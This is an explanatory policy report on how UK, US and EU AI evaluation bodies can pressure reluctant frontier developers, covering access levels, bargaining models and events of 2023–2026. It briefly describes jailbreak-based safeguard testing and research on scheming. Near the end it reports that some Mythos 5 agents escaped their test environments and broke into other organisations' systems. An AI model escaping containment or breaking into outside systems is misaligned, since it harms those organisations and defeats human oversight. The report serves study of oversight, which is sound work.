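# How Government AI Evaluation Bodies Can Influence Frontier Developers That Resist Oversight

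## Evaluation bodies, frontier developers and the sources of leverage

Frontier developers, such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, are companies that build AI models at or near the highest level of capability. Evaluation bodies are governmental or independent organisations that test those models for dangerous capabilities and weak safeguards. Britain founded the first governmental one in November 2023, and ten other countries have followed, according to *Britain's AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act* (Cavanaugh and Camilleri, 2026). Most of these bodies cannot order a developer to do anything. They have to ask to see an unreleased model, and a developer that dislikes their findings can usually release the model anyway. Their influence therefore depends on leverage, meaning their ability to change what a developer loses by refusing or gains by agreeing.

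### What evaluators test and what they need to see

A model evaluation is a structured test of what a model can do, what it tends to do, or how well its safeguards hold. *Developing a Framework for Secure Third-Party Access to Frontier AI* (Hurel, Glantz and Cuthbert, 2026), published by the London think tank RUSI with Google's support, describes four common kinds. Dangerous-capability assessments measure whether a model could enable large-scale harm, for instance by helping someone develop a biological weapon or by automating a cyberattack. Propensity assessments look for behaviour that nobody asked for, such as deception or sabotage. In safeguard testing, evaluators attack the model's protections, often by "jailbreaking" it, that is, finding a wording that gets it to answer a request it should refuse. Human-uplift studies examine what a malicious person could accomplish with the model's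 help.

How much an evaluator learns from any of these depends on access. *Expanding External Access To Frontier AI Models For Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues, 2026) uses the field's customary scale of black-box, grey-box and white-box access. With black-box access, the evaluator sends the model questions and reads the answers. Grey-box access adds a partial view of the internals, such as the probability the model assigned to each possible next word, and often the ability to fine-tune the model (train it further) on data the evaluator picks. White-box access exposes the whole computation and, on most definitions, the weights, which are the model's trained parameters. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage and colleagues, 2026) adds a separate category, "outside-the-box" access, for source code, training details, logs and internal documents.

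Access to a "helpful-only" model with the filters off matters more to evaluators than its place on the scale suggests. The public product sits behind filters, and its developer has trained it to decline dangerous requests, so a tester who asks it about nerve agents and gets a refusal learns little about what the model knows. A helpful-only version never had that training. Charnock and colleagues class this as black-box access, since the tester still sees only outputs, while Brundage and colleagues place it outside that category. *AI Forensics Across White-, Grey-, and Black-Box Access* (2026) uses "grey-box" in yet another sense, to mean access to the logs and settings of a deployed system without any view of the model's internals. A body that negotiates for "grey-box access" would do well to list the items it means.

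Shallow access and short testing periods both limit what evaluators can find. Testers can try only a tiny fraction of the possible inputs, and Charnock and colleagues report that black-box methods have proved unreliable for finding jailbreaks and backdoors (hidden triggers that change a model's behaviour). The European Union's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI treats 20 business days as appropriate for most evaluations, yet AISI and the private evaluator Apollo Research had less than a week with Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5. In three weeks or less, evaluators can usually run the tests they already have, but they rarely have time to design new ones or repeat those that failed.

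Before release, all of this requires the developer's cooperation because the model runs only on computers the developer controls and has no public interface. After release, anyone can open an account, but filters and usage limits obscure what the model can do, and any harm may already have begun. Open-weight models are the exception, because their developers publish the parameters and anyone with suitable hardware can run them. For other models, *AI Forensics* treats an outside regulator called in after an incident as the typical black-box investigator, who can examine more than inputs and outputs only with help from whoever holds the model.

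### The bodies and their mandates

Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI) is a directorate of the government's science and technology department. It was called the AI Safety Institute until February 2025. Kyle (2025), then science secretary, told the chair of a parliamentary committee that the new name better matched the institute's focus on risks with security implications, such as weapons development, cyberattacks and fraud. According to Hurel and colleagues, AISI assessed 30 models between 2023 and 2025. It has funding and can pay more than the rest of the civil service, but it has no legal power to make a company share a model. Cavanaugh and Camilleri point out that only legislation could give it that power.

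AISI's American counterpart, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), is part of the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the Commerce Department's measurement and standards agency. CAISI works through voluntary agreements. Nextgov/FCW's *Commerce AI center will evaluate Google Deepmind, Microsoft and xAI models* reported that under the agreements CAISI announced in May 2026, it tests models in classified settings, some with their safeguards reduced or removed. CAISI's position is weaker than AISI's in almost every respect. ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026) reported that its budget was about an eighth of AISI's and that it had no permanent leader. It had also stopped publishing its research, thereby giving up one of the few sources of leverage such a body can use on its own. Two former officials, speaking anonymously, said that the White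 House had recently asked CAISI staff to report informally to a White House office.

Congress has not yet established CAISI in law. A bill to do so, with $20 million a year in funding, cleared a House committee unanimously in June 2026. Its sponsor called that sum insufficient and proposed $100 million, then withdrew the amendment, according to Roll Call's *Federal AI security center measure advanced by House Science* (2026). Vedomosti's *Республиканцы в США пытаются закрепить слабое регулирование ИИ* (2026) reported that in late November House Republicans still hoped to pass legislation establishing the centre, now with $100 million a year, before the new Congress sits in January 2027. The centre was called the US AI Safety Institute until June 2025. ABC News gives its latest title as the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence, or CAISSI, though CAISI remains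 the more familiar abbreviation.

The AI Office, part of the European Commission, supervises providers of general-purpose AI models under the AI Act, the EU's 2024 law. It can demand access, whereas the other bodies request it.

Among the independent evaluators, METR measures how well AI systems can carry out substantial tasks, and Apollo Research specialises in "scheming", the covert pursuit of aims that a model's developers did not intend. Neither has any public authority. An evaluator in this position relies on developers to invite it back, which gives it a reason to be tactful about the last model it tested.

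| Body | Status and funding | Legal power over developers | What it needs from them |
|---|---|---|---|
| AISI | UK government directorate; about £66m a year | None | Unreleased models, versions without safeguards, time |
| CAISI | Part of NIST, US Commerce Department; about $10m a year | None; voluntary agreements | Unreleased models and technical information |
| AI Office | Part of the European Commission; EU public money | Supervises providers; can demand access | Complete and accurate answers |
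| METR | Private nonprofit | None | Access, information, consent to publish |
| Apollo Research | Private firm | None | Access, information, consent to publish |

### Finding facts, setting rules, imposing penalties

Overseeing AI developers involves three separate jobs, which news reports often blur by calling AISI and CAISI watchdogs. The first is finding out what a model can do, such as whether it can help a novice make a pathogen. The second is deciding what follows if it can, for instance that no company may release such a model without certain safeguards. The third is fining or stopping a company that does so anyway. In American car safety, a single federal agency both runs the crash tests and sets the standards, whereas most AI evaluation bodies are responsible only for fact-finding.

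In January 2026 the British AI minister, Kanishka Narayan, was asked in writing what the government could do to delay or prohibit a model that AISI judged a serious risk for chemical, biological or nuclear weapons. He cited sector-specific laws, including the Procurement Act 2023, which can keep risky suppliers out of public contracts, but named no power to block a release, according to Parallel Parliament's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026). In June a member of the House of Lords asked for legislation that would let AISI delay or prevent dangerous launches. A minister replied that sector regulators were best placed to handle AI risks, according to Westminster Brief's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026). By August Narayan was willing to consider compulsory testing if it proved necessary, ITPro's *Reports* noted. But at the end of November the prime minister was still asking companies to be transparent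 and offering them AISI's help, according to 10 Downing Street's *We need to draw a line in the sand*.

The formal position in the United States is similar. An executive order of June 2026 set up a framework under which developers may give the government access to a new model for up to 30 days before sharing it with other trusted partners. The order expressly rules out compulsory licensing. On 10 November, two members of the House introduced a bill that would make reviews mandatory. According to MeriTalk's *Gottheimer Pushes Mandatory AI Reviews, CISA Resources*, the Commerce Department would write the rules. The National Security Agency would examine the models and make recommendations, and deployment would generally depend on those recommendations.

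Opinions differ on whether evaluation bodies should also have regulatory powers. The Ada Lovelace Institute, a British research group, argued in July 2026 for a dedicated regulator that could compel access, set conditions for release and intervene after harm. According to MLex's *UK AI model testing leaves regulatory enforcement gap, says top research group* (2026), the institute complained that AISI finds risks but nobody is then obliged to act on them. The Institute for Law & AI (LawAI) sees a danger in linking evaluation too closely to enforcement. Germany decided in June 2026 to create its own institute and is starting it inside two agencies that have enforcement powers. LawAI suggests that a developer might share less for fear that one of these agencies would use voluntarily shared information to ask the European Commission for enforcement action. LawAI would therefore give the agencies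 only general findings that don't identify any developer.

LawAI's concern is a prediction, and LawAI cites no developer that has withheld a model for this reason. The concern also applies only to voluntary access, whereas the Ada Lovelace proposal would make access compulsory. An arrangement between the two looks worst, where an institute has to ask for models but works alongside an agency that can punish the company for what testing reveals.

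A fact-finding body that cannot impose penalties can still have influence if another authority adopts its work. *How AI's Soft Law Sandcastles Can Become Hard Law Skyscrapers* (Liu, 2026) traces how this happened in cybersecurity. In 2014 NIST issued a voluntary framework for managing security risks. Two years later federal auditors reorganised their annual reviews around it, and in 2017 the White House gave agencies 90 days to report on how they were implementing it. Agencies that did badly risked trouble with their technology budgets. Contractors followed, and states including Ohio gave companies that met such standards a defence against lawsuits over data breaches, all without NIST penalising anyone. Liu contrasts this with the Obama administration's voluntary privacy principles of 2012, which never became law. The government was not Facebook's customer and had no budget to withhold, so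 the principles depended on Congress, where a 2015 draft bill found no sponsor.

Liu thinks AI resembles the cybersecurity case because the federal government buys a lot of it. The comparison is plausible but limited, since the 2017 order bound agencies that the president already controlled, and the framework remains voluntary for private infrastructure companies. A developer with enough other customers can turn down a government contract.

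### Forms of resistance, and the reasons for them

A developer that wants to avoid an evaluation or its consequences can refuse access. Hurel and colleagues cite research that found some major companies gave outsiders almost no access to unreleased models. A developer can also delay access, which close to a launch has much the same effect as refusing it. It can grant access but limit what evaluators may publish, usually through a non-disclosure agreement. It can also lobby legislators to weaken a rule before it passes, or sue to overturn a rule or an order.

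Compliance on paper is harder to spot. A developer might offer a few days of black-box access to an early version that differs from the one it later sells, add a yes-or-no assurance about its own test results, and then truthfully announce that outsiders had tested the model. Any one of these limits can be innocent. OpenAI once assured METR that METR's findings did not contradict OpenAI's internal results. That assurance was useful, but an evaluator that receives only an assurance cannot check it.

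Developers also resist for good reasons. Evaluators who see a model's output probabilities may be able to work out its size and architecture, which are trade secrets, and those who work for several companies may carry know-how from one to another. A leaked list of ways around a model's safeguards would help attackers. Providing safe access takes staff time, and a long evaluation can delay a launch. A developer may also think a test is unsound, sometimes correctly, because hurried evaluators with little context can overestimate a danger as well as miss one. Charnock and colleagues propose reducing false alarms by giving evaluators more time and information, so a company's objection to sloppy testing can be an argument for giving evaluators more access.

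They believe that developers can manage most of the other risks too, by holding tests on their own premises, using accounts that expire and recording who opens which file. They add that the benefits may well outweigh the drawbacks, since companies often volunteer for outside assessments. That inference is weak, because companies mostly volunteer for short, shallow assessments, which burden them least. Still, an evaluation body can use the safeguards to test a refusal, by offering the one that addresses the developer's stated objection and seeing whether the developer still refuses.

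### The levers

Every lever changes what the developer gets if it makes no agreement (its fallback) or what an agreement is worth to it. Levers that involve a penalty must also be credible threats, meaning that the developer expects someone to carry them out.

An evaluation body can use some sources of leverage on its own. It can offer an agreement in which the developer provides early access to its model in return for expert testing. It can publish its findings, or the fact that a developer refused it access, so that customers, investors and legislators take notice. Once a model is public, the body can test it without permission, through the ordinary product or the published weights.

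Other authorities have their own leverage over developers, and an evaluator's findings may prompt them to use it. Government buyers can make a contract depend on a supplier's conduct. Legislatures can require developers to publish safety plans or report incidents. Attorneys general and consumer-protection agencies can investigate, demand documents and sue. A national government can use export controls to restrict who may receive a model. The European Commission can demand access to a model under the AI Act and fine a provider that breaks the law.

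## When a reluctant developer agrees: what bargaining theory says

A developer that dislikes outside testing may still agree to it if refusing would leave it worse off. Most of the theory about that choice comes from work on other subjects, such as divorce law, pollution control and military threats. In each case, one side wants something it cannot simply take, and the other side's answer depends on what it expects to happen if it refuses.

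### Fallback and reservation point

Roger Fisher and William Ury's *Getting to Yes* (1981), a widely read handbook on negotiation, advises each side to work out beforehand what it will do if the talks fail. Fisher and Ury call the best of those options a side's BATNA, or "best alternative to a negotiated agreement". They argue that bargaining power depends mostly on how attractive each side finds its BATNA. A rich company with a bad BATNA can be in a weaker position than a small agency with a good one.

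A party's fallback determines its reservation point, the worst terms it would accept rather than walk away. A developer that can release a model next month without outside testing, and expects no trouble for doing so, will agree only to testing that burdens it very little or brings something it wants, such as advice from government weapons experts. If it expects to lose a contract by refusing, it will accept delays and disclosures up to the point where they hurt it as much as losing the contract would. The institute has a reservation point too. A week of testing the filtered public version may be better than nothing, but the institute does better to decline a test so shallow that a clean result would mislead people. An agreement is possible only if some terms are acceptable to both, and a mediator can sometimes help them find those terms.

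### Bargaining in the shadow of the law

In a divorce, the fallback is whatever a judge would order. Mnookin and Kornhauser (1979), in *Bargaining in the Shadow of the Law*, estimate that fewer than one in ten American divorces involved a dispute contested in court. The law still influenced the rest, because neither spouse would accept a settlement worse than the likely judgment. They imagine a rule that gives mothers custody and fathers two weekends a month, which provides each parent with what they call "bargaining chips". A father who wants more time can still get it, but he has to offer the mother something she values more than the time she gives up.

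A legal power can matter even if officials almost never use it. If an authority could order a test, a developer would have little reason to hold out for terms much better than the order would impose. The two might then agree on terms that suit both, such as a longer test at a more convenient time.

Uncertainty about the law complicates this, because people feel differently about risk. Mnookin and Kornhauser compare having half of a child's time for certain with a coin toss for all or none of it. A risk-averse parent would settle for less than half to avoid the toss, while another would rather gamble. A developer about to sell shares might likewise concede a lot to remove a small chance of a ruinous order. The cost of a dispute and each side's ability to bear it also matter, which favours a company with a large legal department over a small agency.

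It is less certain how closely real bargainers follow the law. *The Elusive Shadow of the Law*, based on interviews with a small sample of recently divorced people, treated the law's influence as an open question and proposed that it depends on how people frame their claims, how they use lawyers and whom they ask for information. Frontier developers have many lawyers, but even good lawyers can misjudge how an agency will use a power it has never used.

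### Agreeing to avoid a law that does not exist yet

Most evaluation bodies negotiate without compulsory powers, so the relevant law is one that a legislature might pass later. The economists Segerson and Miceli modelled this situation for pollution in *Voluntary Approaches to Environmental Protection* (1997), in which a regulator offers a firm a voluntary agreement and a legislature may impose a requirement if the talks fail. They followed it with the journal article *Voluntary Environmental Agreements* (1998).

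The firm will accept any terms that cost it no more than the cost of the mandatory rule multiplied by the probability of that rule. If a law would cost the firm $100 million and the firm thinks it has a 40% chance of passing, the firm will accept terms costing up to $40 million. Segerson and Miceli found that with a single firm, some mutually beneficial agreement always exists, and the agreed cut in pollution is generally larger when the law is more likely to pass. If the probability is high enough, the cut can reach the level that is best for society, but this is not guaranteed.

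The finding that an agreement always exists does not mean the agreement will require much of the firm. If the chance of legislation is 1%, the firm will sign something that costs it 1% of what the law would. A signed access agreement is therefore poor evidence that an institute has leverage. Similarly, *Self-Regulation, Taxation and Public Voluntary Environmental Agreements* (Lyon, 2000) argues that governments may turn to weak tools, such as American programmes that offered firms modest technical help and good publicity, because political opposition has ruled out stronger ones.

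When several firms are involved, each can hope that the others will do enough to prevent the law. Segerson and Miceli found that this free-riding can make an agreement less likely. Dawson and Segerson (2000), in *Voluntary Agreements with Industries*, studied a threatened tax on a whole industry and found that a group of firms would still have reason to take part, while the rest would benefit without contributing. A threat against the company that refuses avoids the problem, because other companies' good behaviour does not protect it.

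A firm can also act voluntarily before negotiations start. In the original model, the firm takes the probability of legislation as given. In *Negotiating a Voluntary Agreement when Firms Self-Regulate*, Fleckinger and Glachant (2010) let the regulator raise that probability through effort, such as gathering evidence for legislators. If the firm has already cleaned up a little, the regulator has less to gain from a law and puts in less effort. Legislation becomes less likely, so the firm gets an easier agreement. In their model, voluntary action makes society worse off when a negotiated agreement follows, but better off when the regulator can only legislate. This result depends on the regulator being able to influence how likely the law is. If it can influence only how strict the law is, voluntary action doesn't affect welfare.

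A developer's own safety policy could have the same effect. It may reduce risk, and may also persuade legislators that they don't need to act.

### A simple version, with two probabilities

In these models, a firm that signs an agreement avoids the law it might otherwise face. AI developers cannot always count on this, because one part of a government may punish a company that has cooperated with another part. A simple model of their choice therefore needs both the probability that the government acts against a developer that signs and the probability that it acts against one that refuses.

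Let D be the developer's net loss from complying, including staff time, a delayed launch and the risk to trade secrets, minus any benefit from the testing. Let L be its loss from a sanction, such as the export-control order the US government used against Anthropic in June 2026. The developer thinks it will suffer the sanction with probability q if it refuses and r if it complies.

Refusing then costs qL on average, and complying costs D + rL. The developer agrees if D + rL is no more than qL, which rearranges to:

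D ≤ (q − r)L

Suppose that complying costs $120 million, the sanction costs $400 million and the chance of the sanction after a refusal is 0.5. If complying removes any chance of the sanction, r is zero and the right-hand side is 0.5 × 400, or $200 million. The developer agrees, because 120 is less than 200. If it still faces a 0.3 chance of the sanction after complying, the right-hand side falls to 0.2 × 400, or $80 million, and the developer refuses, even though the sanction and the risk of refusing haven't changed. The table adds variations, all with invented figures and with compliance costing $120 million.

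| Chance of sanction after refusal (q) | Chance after compliance (r) | Cost of sanction (L) | Most the developer will bear | Its decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0 | $400m | $200m | Agrees |
| 0.5 | 0.2 | $400m | $120m | Just agrees |
| 0.5 | 0.3 | $400m | $80m | Refuses |
| 0.7 | 0.5 | $400m | $80m | Refuses |
| 0.5 | 0.3 | $800m | $160m | Agrees |

Arbitrary punishment weakens leverage. A government that becomes more aggressive towards every developer, whether or not it cooperates, may raise the risk of refusing (q) from 0.5 to 0.7 and the risk of complying (r) from 0.3 to 0.5. It gains no leverage, because the difference is still 0.2. A heavier sanction helps as long as refusing remains riskier than complying, as the last row shows. But if the two risks are equal, the right-hand side is zero however large the sanction, and a developer has no reason to accept any burden to comply.

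In these terms, LawAI worries that housing an evaluation institute inside an enforcement agency raises r. Sloppy testing also raises r, because a false alarm can lead to a penalty for a company whose model is safe. An evaluation body can reduce that risk on its own by testing more carefully. It can also raise q by testing public products, so that a developer can't keep a dangerous ability secret by refusing. This only works if another authority is ready to act on the results.

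The formula simplifies by assuming that the developer is neutral towards risk and makes a single decision, although developers release new models every few months. The result also depends on what the developer believes. A government that would never punish a cooperative company gets no benefit from its restraint if the company expects to be punished anyway.

### Making threats and assurances believable

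The economist Thomas Schelling, in *The Strategy of Conflict* (1960), asked why anyone should believe a threat that would hurt the person who carries it out. A government that bans a useful model loses the use of it, so a developer may doubt that the ban will come. Schelling answered that the threatener can make a commitment, either by giving up the freedom to back down or by making backing down harmful to itself. A government can do this with a statute that imposes fines automatically, or with a public ultimatum that would embarrass a minister who dropped it. Promises also need commitment, because a party that already has what it wanted may be tempted to break its word.

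*Militarized Compellent Threats, 1918–2001* (Sechser, 2011) credits Schelling with distinguishing threats that deter from threats that compel. A threat meant to stop a developer from releasing an untested model is a deterrent, and the developer can comply by doing nothing. A threat meant to make the developer hand over the model demands an action, so it needs a deadline, and the developer has to give way where its rivals can see.

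Scholars of international relations have more recently studied the other half of the bargain, the assurance that a party which complies will escape the penalty. Pauly (2025), in *The Art of Coercion*, observes that strong states get their way through coercion only about a third of the time. He argues that they often fail because their targets expect punishment whether or not they comply, and he illustrates this with the efforts to stop the nuclear programmes of South Africa, Iraq, Libya and Iran. *Coercion and the Credibility of Assurances* (Cebul, Dafoe and Monteiro, 2021) argues that greater power makes a state's threats more believable and its assurances less so, although a reputation for restraint helps make its assurances credible.

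Assurances do not always change the outcome. *Threats and Assurances in Crisis Bargaining* models disputes between states and concludes that threats are widely useful, but assurances are necessary only when war would break out without them. In the worked example, likewise, cutting r from 0.2 to zero does not change the response to a $120 million demand, because the developer would have agreed anyway. The cut matters only if the government wants to demand more.

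Unlike states at war, a government can reassure a company by writing a promise into a contract or statute that courts can enforce. Governments do not always do this. In the terms of one voluntary programme, the US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) told firms that taking part would bring "no relief from normal enforcement attention" (quoted in Innes and Sam, 2008). A later EPA programme, Performance Track, offered participants less frequent reporting, more flexible air permits and faster reviews of water permits. An AI institute could offer comparable benefits only with the consent of the agencies that grant them. It can promise how it will handle its own findings, but it cannot make promises on behalf of a prosecutor or a trade ministry.

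An assurance can also be too generous. *Nonpoint pollution control* (Segerson and Wu, 2006) models farmers who can avoid a tax by keeping a lake clean. If the threat of the tax disappears once they have met the target, they have no reason to keep the lake clean the following year, and a regulator who foresees this may not keep a promise to leave them alone. The paper's solution is to renew the threat each period, so that farmers avoid the tax only while they meet the target. The equivalent for an AI developer would be protection that covers one model, with the developer having to cooperate again to protect the next.

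Two sides that don't trust each other can divide an exchange into small steps. Mnookin and Kornhauser borrow an example from Schelling in which two people will each give a million dollars to the Red Cross only if the other does too. Each fears that the other will cheat, so they alternate small gifts, and neither risks more than one instalment. An institute and a developer could begin with one narrow test under agreed confidentiality rules and widen access after each has seen how the other behaves.

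### The developer's leverage over the government

Developers also have leverage, most of which works by reducing q or L. Their most direct leverage is that governments want to use their models. An order that cuts a company off also deprives the armed forces or the civil service of its products, so officials may hesitate to issue it. The threat of a small fine that leaves the government's access intact can be more believable than the threat of a ban.

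A company can also leave a market. Suppose the country making the threat is worth $200 million to the developer in the worked example. A sanction that applies only to business there cannot cost the developer more than that, because it can withdraw. Even with complete assurance, the developer will then spend at most 0.5 × $200 million, or $100 million, on complying, so it refuses to spend $120 million. Small countries face this limit sooner than large ones.

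Lawsuits affect both probabilities. They weaken a government that has a poor case against a refusing company. If the developer thinks a court is as likely to strike down a sanction as to uphold it, q falls from 0.5 to 0.25, and the developer refuses again. But courts can help a government whose main problem is that companies don't trust it to spare those that cooperate. In the case where r was 0.3, a court that reliably struck down penalties against cooperative companies and upheld those against companies that refused would reduce r to zero, and the developer would agree.

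Political allies can prevent a threat of legislation from forming. *Voluntary Agreements under Endogenous Legislative Threats* (Glachant, 2003) treats the chance of legislation as the outcome of a lobbying contest rather than as fixed. In such a model, a polluter that spends money on lobbyists improves the outcome it can expect if talks fail, before it starts negotiating. A developer with allies in the legislature has the same advantage, and an evaluation body that is part of the civil service or a charity usually has little freedom to lobby back.

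### The enforcement pyramid

A regulator needs more than one sanction if its threats have to be believable and its penalties have to depend on conduct. *Responsive Regulation* (Ayres and Braithwaite, 1992) proposes an enforcement pyramid, with persuasion at the base, followed by warning letters, civil penalties, criminal penalties, suspension of a licence and finally its withdrawal. The regulator begins with persuasion, moves up a level if the company does not cooperate and comes back down when it does. Most cases should end near the base, because companies know that they will face heavier sanctions if they do not cooperate.

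The design suits both sides of the formula because a company that resists can expect the next step, while one that complies can expect the pressure to ease. Each step is only a little harsher than the last, so the regulator can realistically take it. Regulators whose only sanction is drastic can create neither expectation, because they will rarely use it for an ordinary refusal.

Critics doubt that real regulators can move up and down so neatly. Robert Baldwin and Julia Black argued in *Really Responsive Regulation* (2008) that starting with persuasion may be wrong where a failure could be catastrophic, and that harsh penalties can damage the relationship so badly that the regulator cannot return to persuasion. In *The "Compliance" Trap* (2006), a study of Australia's competition regulator, Christine Parker found that when businesses did not accept that breaking the law was a serious wrong,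 they saw tough enforcement as unfair and lobbied against the regulator.

Both objections apply to frontier AI. A dangerous release may be impossible to undo, which leaves little time for a series of warnings, and large developers have the means to fight a regulator politically. Britain and the United States also have no single body that controls every step of the pyramid, so a developer that refuses AISI or CAISI cannot tell what step, if any, will come next.

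### What companies do when nothing follows from a broken pledge

The best-measured case of a pledge without penalties is the chemical industry's Responsible Care programme. The industry's American trade association created it in 1989 in response to a 1984 accident at a Union Carbide plant in Bhopal, India, which killed thousands of people and damaged the whole industry's reputation. All members had to adopt the programme, which contained ten principles and more than 100 management practices but let each company choose its own targets for reducing pollution. Companies assessed themselves once a year, with no outside check, and the association never expelled anyone for falling short.

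King and Lenox (2000), in *Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions*, tested whether the programme worked by comparing the progress of members and non-members. They used the toxic emissions that American factories must report to the EPA, covering 3,606 facilities and about 1,500 firms from 1987 to 1996, and weighted 246 chemicals by toxicity. They estimated each facility's expected emissions from its size and line of business, then measured how far its reported emissions were above or below that estimate.

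Members improved no faster than non-members. In the simpler analysis they improved more slowly, by roughly a twentieth of a standard deviation a year. That gap was no longer statistically significant once King and Lenox controlled for fixed differences between firms, but this estimate relied only on the few firms that joined or left during the period. Dirtier companies were also more likely to be members. Emissions across the industry fell by nearly half over the decade, so a company could truthfully advertise both its membership and its progress, although the data gave no evidence that membership had caused the progress.

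The study has limits. Emissions are only one of the things the programme covered, members may have reported theirs more honestly than non-members, and the statistical models explain little of the variation between firms. The study also covers only one programme. King and Lenox compare it with the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations, an industry body whose inspections a previous scholar had judged highly successful. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission backed that body, which twice passed its findings on a plant to the commission. In one case, the commission ordered a shutdown.

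Duke Chronicle's *Fuqua study finds pollution problems* (2002) quoted a reply to the research saying that Responsible Care had since replaced its old codes with a new management system and added a security programme that included outside verification. In Tuck School of Business' *The Promise and Peril of Industry Self-Regulation?*, King later wrote that successful programmes discipline their members with pressure from campaign groups or the threat of regulation, and often have third parties check compliance. An evaluation body can do the checking, but it still needs others to supply most of the pressure.

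Fifteen AI companies made comparable pledges to the White House in 2023, when they signed eight voluntary commitments, and Apple followed in 2024. The commitments included adversarial testing, sharing information about risks and protecting model weights from theft. There was no penalty for ignoring them and no system for monitoring them. In *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025) divided the text into 30 yes-or-no indicators and scored all 16 companies on what they had published by the end of 2024. Two researchers scored each item separately. They agreed on about three-quarters of the items and settled the rest with their colleagues.

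The average score was 53%, with OpenAI highest at 83% and Apple lowest at 13%. Of the eight commitments, security for model weights had the lowest average, which is 17% in the paper's abstract and 23% in its results table. The difference comes entirely from Palantir, which has zero in the text and full marks in the table. Every company had reported what its models could do, which also helps to market them. Only OpenAI and Anthropic earned the point for sharing information with the government, through their agreements with the US AI Safety Institute (now CAISI).

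That pattern fits the theory, since companies that face no penalty should mainly do what requires little of them or helps them sell. But the scores are weaker evidence than the pollution data. They record only what companies disclosed, and with one exception the companies had not promised to publish anything, so a company that scored zero may still have good practices, especially in security. Wang and colleagues also had no comparison group of similar companies that had not signed, and they could not establish whether any signatory had acted differently because of its pledge. They recommended that future commitments require each company to report publicly, perhaps after six months, on what it had done and whether it would have done it anyway.

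## Britain's AI Security Institute and the models it was not given

AISI cannot compel a company to hand over a model, so it relies on its reputation and on what it can offer in return. For most of its existence, that was enough to get early access to many of the leading models. In September 2026 it no longer was, for a reason that probably had little to do with AISI's own conduct.

### From Bletchley to the first reports of refusal

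At the British government's Bletchley Park summit in November 2023, leading developers made a voluntary agreement to submit new models to the institute before release. By spring 2024, Politico was reporting that the institute could not get some developers' models, according to Computer Weekly's *Next UK government must be prepared to legislate on AI, say MPs*.

The Commons Science, Innovation and Technology Committee took up those reports in May 2024, in its last report before the general election. It asked the next government to name any developer that had refused access and to publish the company's justification, according to the committee's *We must fundamentally change the way we think about Artificial Intelligence*. A company that wants to look responsible might well mind being named. But naming works less well against a developer that gives AISI a filtered version of a model for a few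 days, because that developer has not refused access outright.

The threat of legislation was weak too. In February 2024 the government said it would consider binding requirements for the most powerful systems, but Computer Weekly noted that ministers and officials had told the committee they saw no need for an AI-specific law. In Segerson and Miceli's model, a firm that expects no law will sign only agreements that cost it very little. AISI had nevertheless assessed 30 models by the end of 2025, which suggests that developers benefited from the assessments.

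### What AISI offers in return

Developers that give AISI their models are repaid partly in free expert work on those models. Lord Vallance, then a minister, told the House of Lords in July 2025 that AISI finds the weak points in companies' models and works in a way that lets the companies build in the necessary protections, according to Parallel Parliament. A developer would rather learn about a new jailbreak privately from AISI than find out after launch that criminals are using it.

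AISI can also draw on knowledge that a company cannot easily hire. When ministers renamed it in February 2025, they tied it more closely to the parts of government that deal with weapons and crime. The Department for Science, Innovation & Technology's *Tackling AI security risks to unleash growth and deliver Plan for Change* lists the Ministry of Defence's science laboratory, the National Cyber Security Centre and the wider national security community among AISI's partners. It also lists a new team on criminal misuse, run jointly with the Home Office. A developer that wants to know whether its model reveals important information about nerve agents needs to ask someone who can recognise that information, and much of the knowledge required is secret.

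AISI's testing can also make a developer's claims more credible. In April 2026 Anthropic limited its first Mythos model to selected organisations because of the model's skill at hacking, which a sceptic could have taken for marketing. AISI tested the model, and the technology secretary, Liz Kendall, told British companies in an open letter that the institute had found it "substantially more capable at cyber offence" than anything it had assessed before. Computer Weekly's *UK businesses must face up to AI threat, says government* reported that AISI also put the doubling time of frontier models' capabilities at four months, down from eight. AISI's assessment of Mythos gave the government grounds for its warning and supported Anthropic's account of the model.

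An endorsement of this kind has value only if the endorser is free to embarrass the company. AISI later published a post on "unsanctioned agent behaviour" by Mythos 5, after Anthropic admitted that some of its agents had escaped their test environments and broken into other organisations' systems.

In October 2026 the government announced an additional £120 million for AISI, according to The Straits Times' *Britain pledges more funding to guard against AI risks*. The money should make AISI's offer to developers better, because better-equipped testers can find more and waste less of a developer's time. That lowers the developer's net burden of taking part (D in the previous section's formula), but it does not increase the consequences of refusing. American developers also have a partial substitute for AISI at home, since CAISI tests models in classified settings and can call on American weapons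 experts.

### September and October 2026

On 1 September Anthropic released Claude Mythos 5.1, a model with relaxed safeguards, to approved partners in Project Glasswing, its programme for finding and fixing flaws in important software. AISI had not tested it. This was the first time Anthropic had left the institute out of pre-release testing, according to ITPro's *Anthropic reportedly withholds access to Mythos 5.1 from UK safety testing body*. The Financial Times reported that Anthropic had given similar American organisations access to the model, and that British officials saw signs of a "wider protectionist shift" among US technology companies.

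AISI's director, Henry de Zoete, gave a milder explanation in a letter to Liam Byrne, the MP who chaired the Commons Business and Trade Committee. He wrote that Anthropic had made clear that nobody outside the United States had the model. He added that AISI was in daily contact with the industry, including Anthropic, and had tested OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra before its public release. ITPro's *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models from UK's AI Security* quoted the letter.

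On 22 September Anthropic launched Claude Opus 5.5, and OpenAI launched GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna. Two days later Politico reported that the White House had asked both companies to keep new models from AISI until the US government had tested them. A British official confirmed the report to Bloomberg the next day. *White House wants US review before UK AI Security Institute tests* (Stan, 2026) reports that the request came from the Office of the National Cyber Director, which advises the president on cybersecurity. A senior American official said the aim was to make sure that US systems were secure before partners received the models. The official added that the companies were American and that this had been the policy for every new frontier model.

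On 11 October the Telegraph reported that the administration had reversed the request, so developers could again give AISI early access without getting into trouble at home (The Straits Times, *US reverses course on Britain's testing of AI models*, 2026). The next day the AI minister, Kanishka Narayan, said that AISI was evaluating the latest generation of models, including Google's Gemini 4 Argon.

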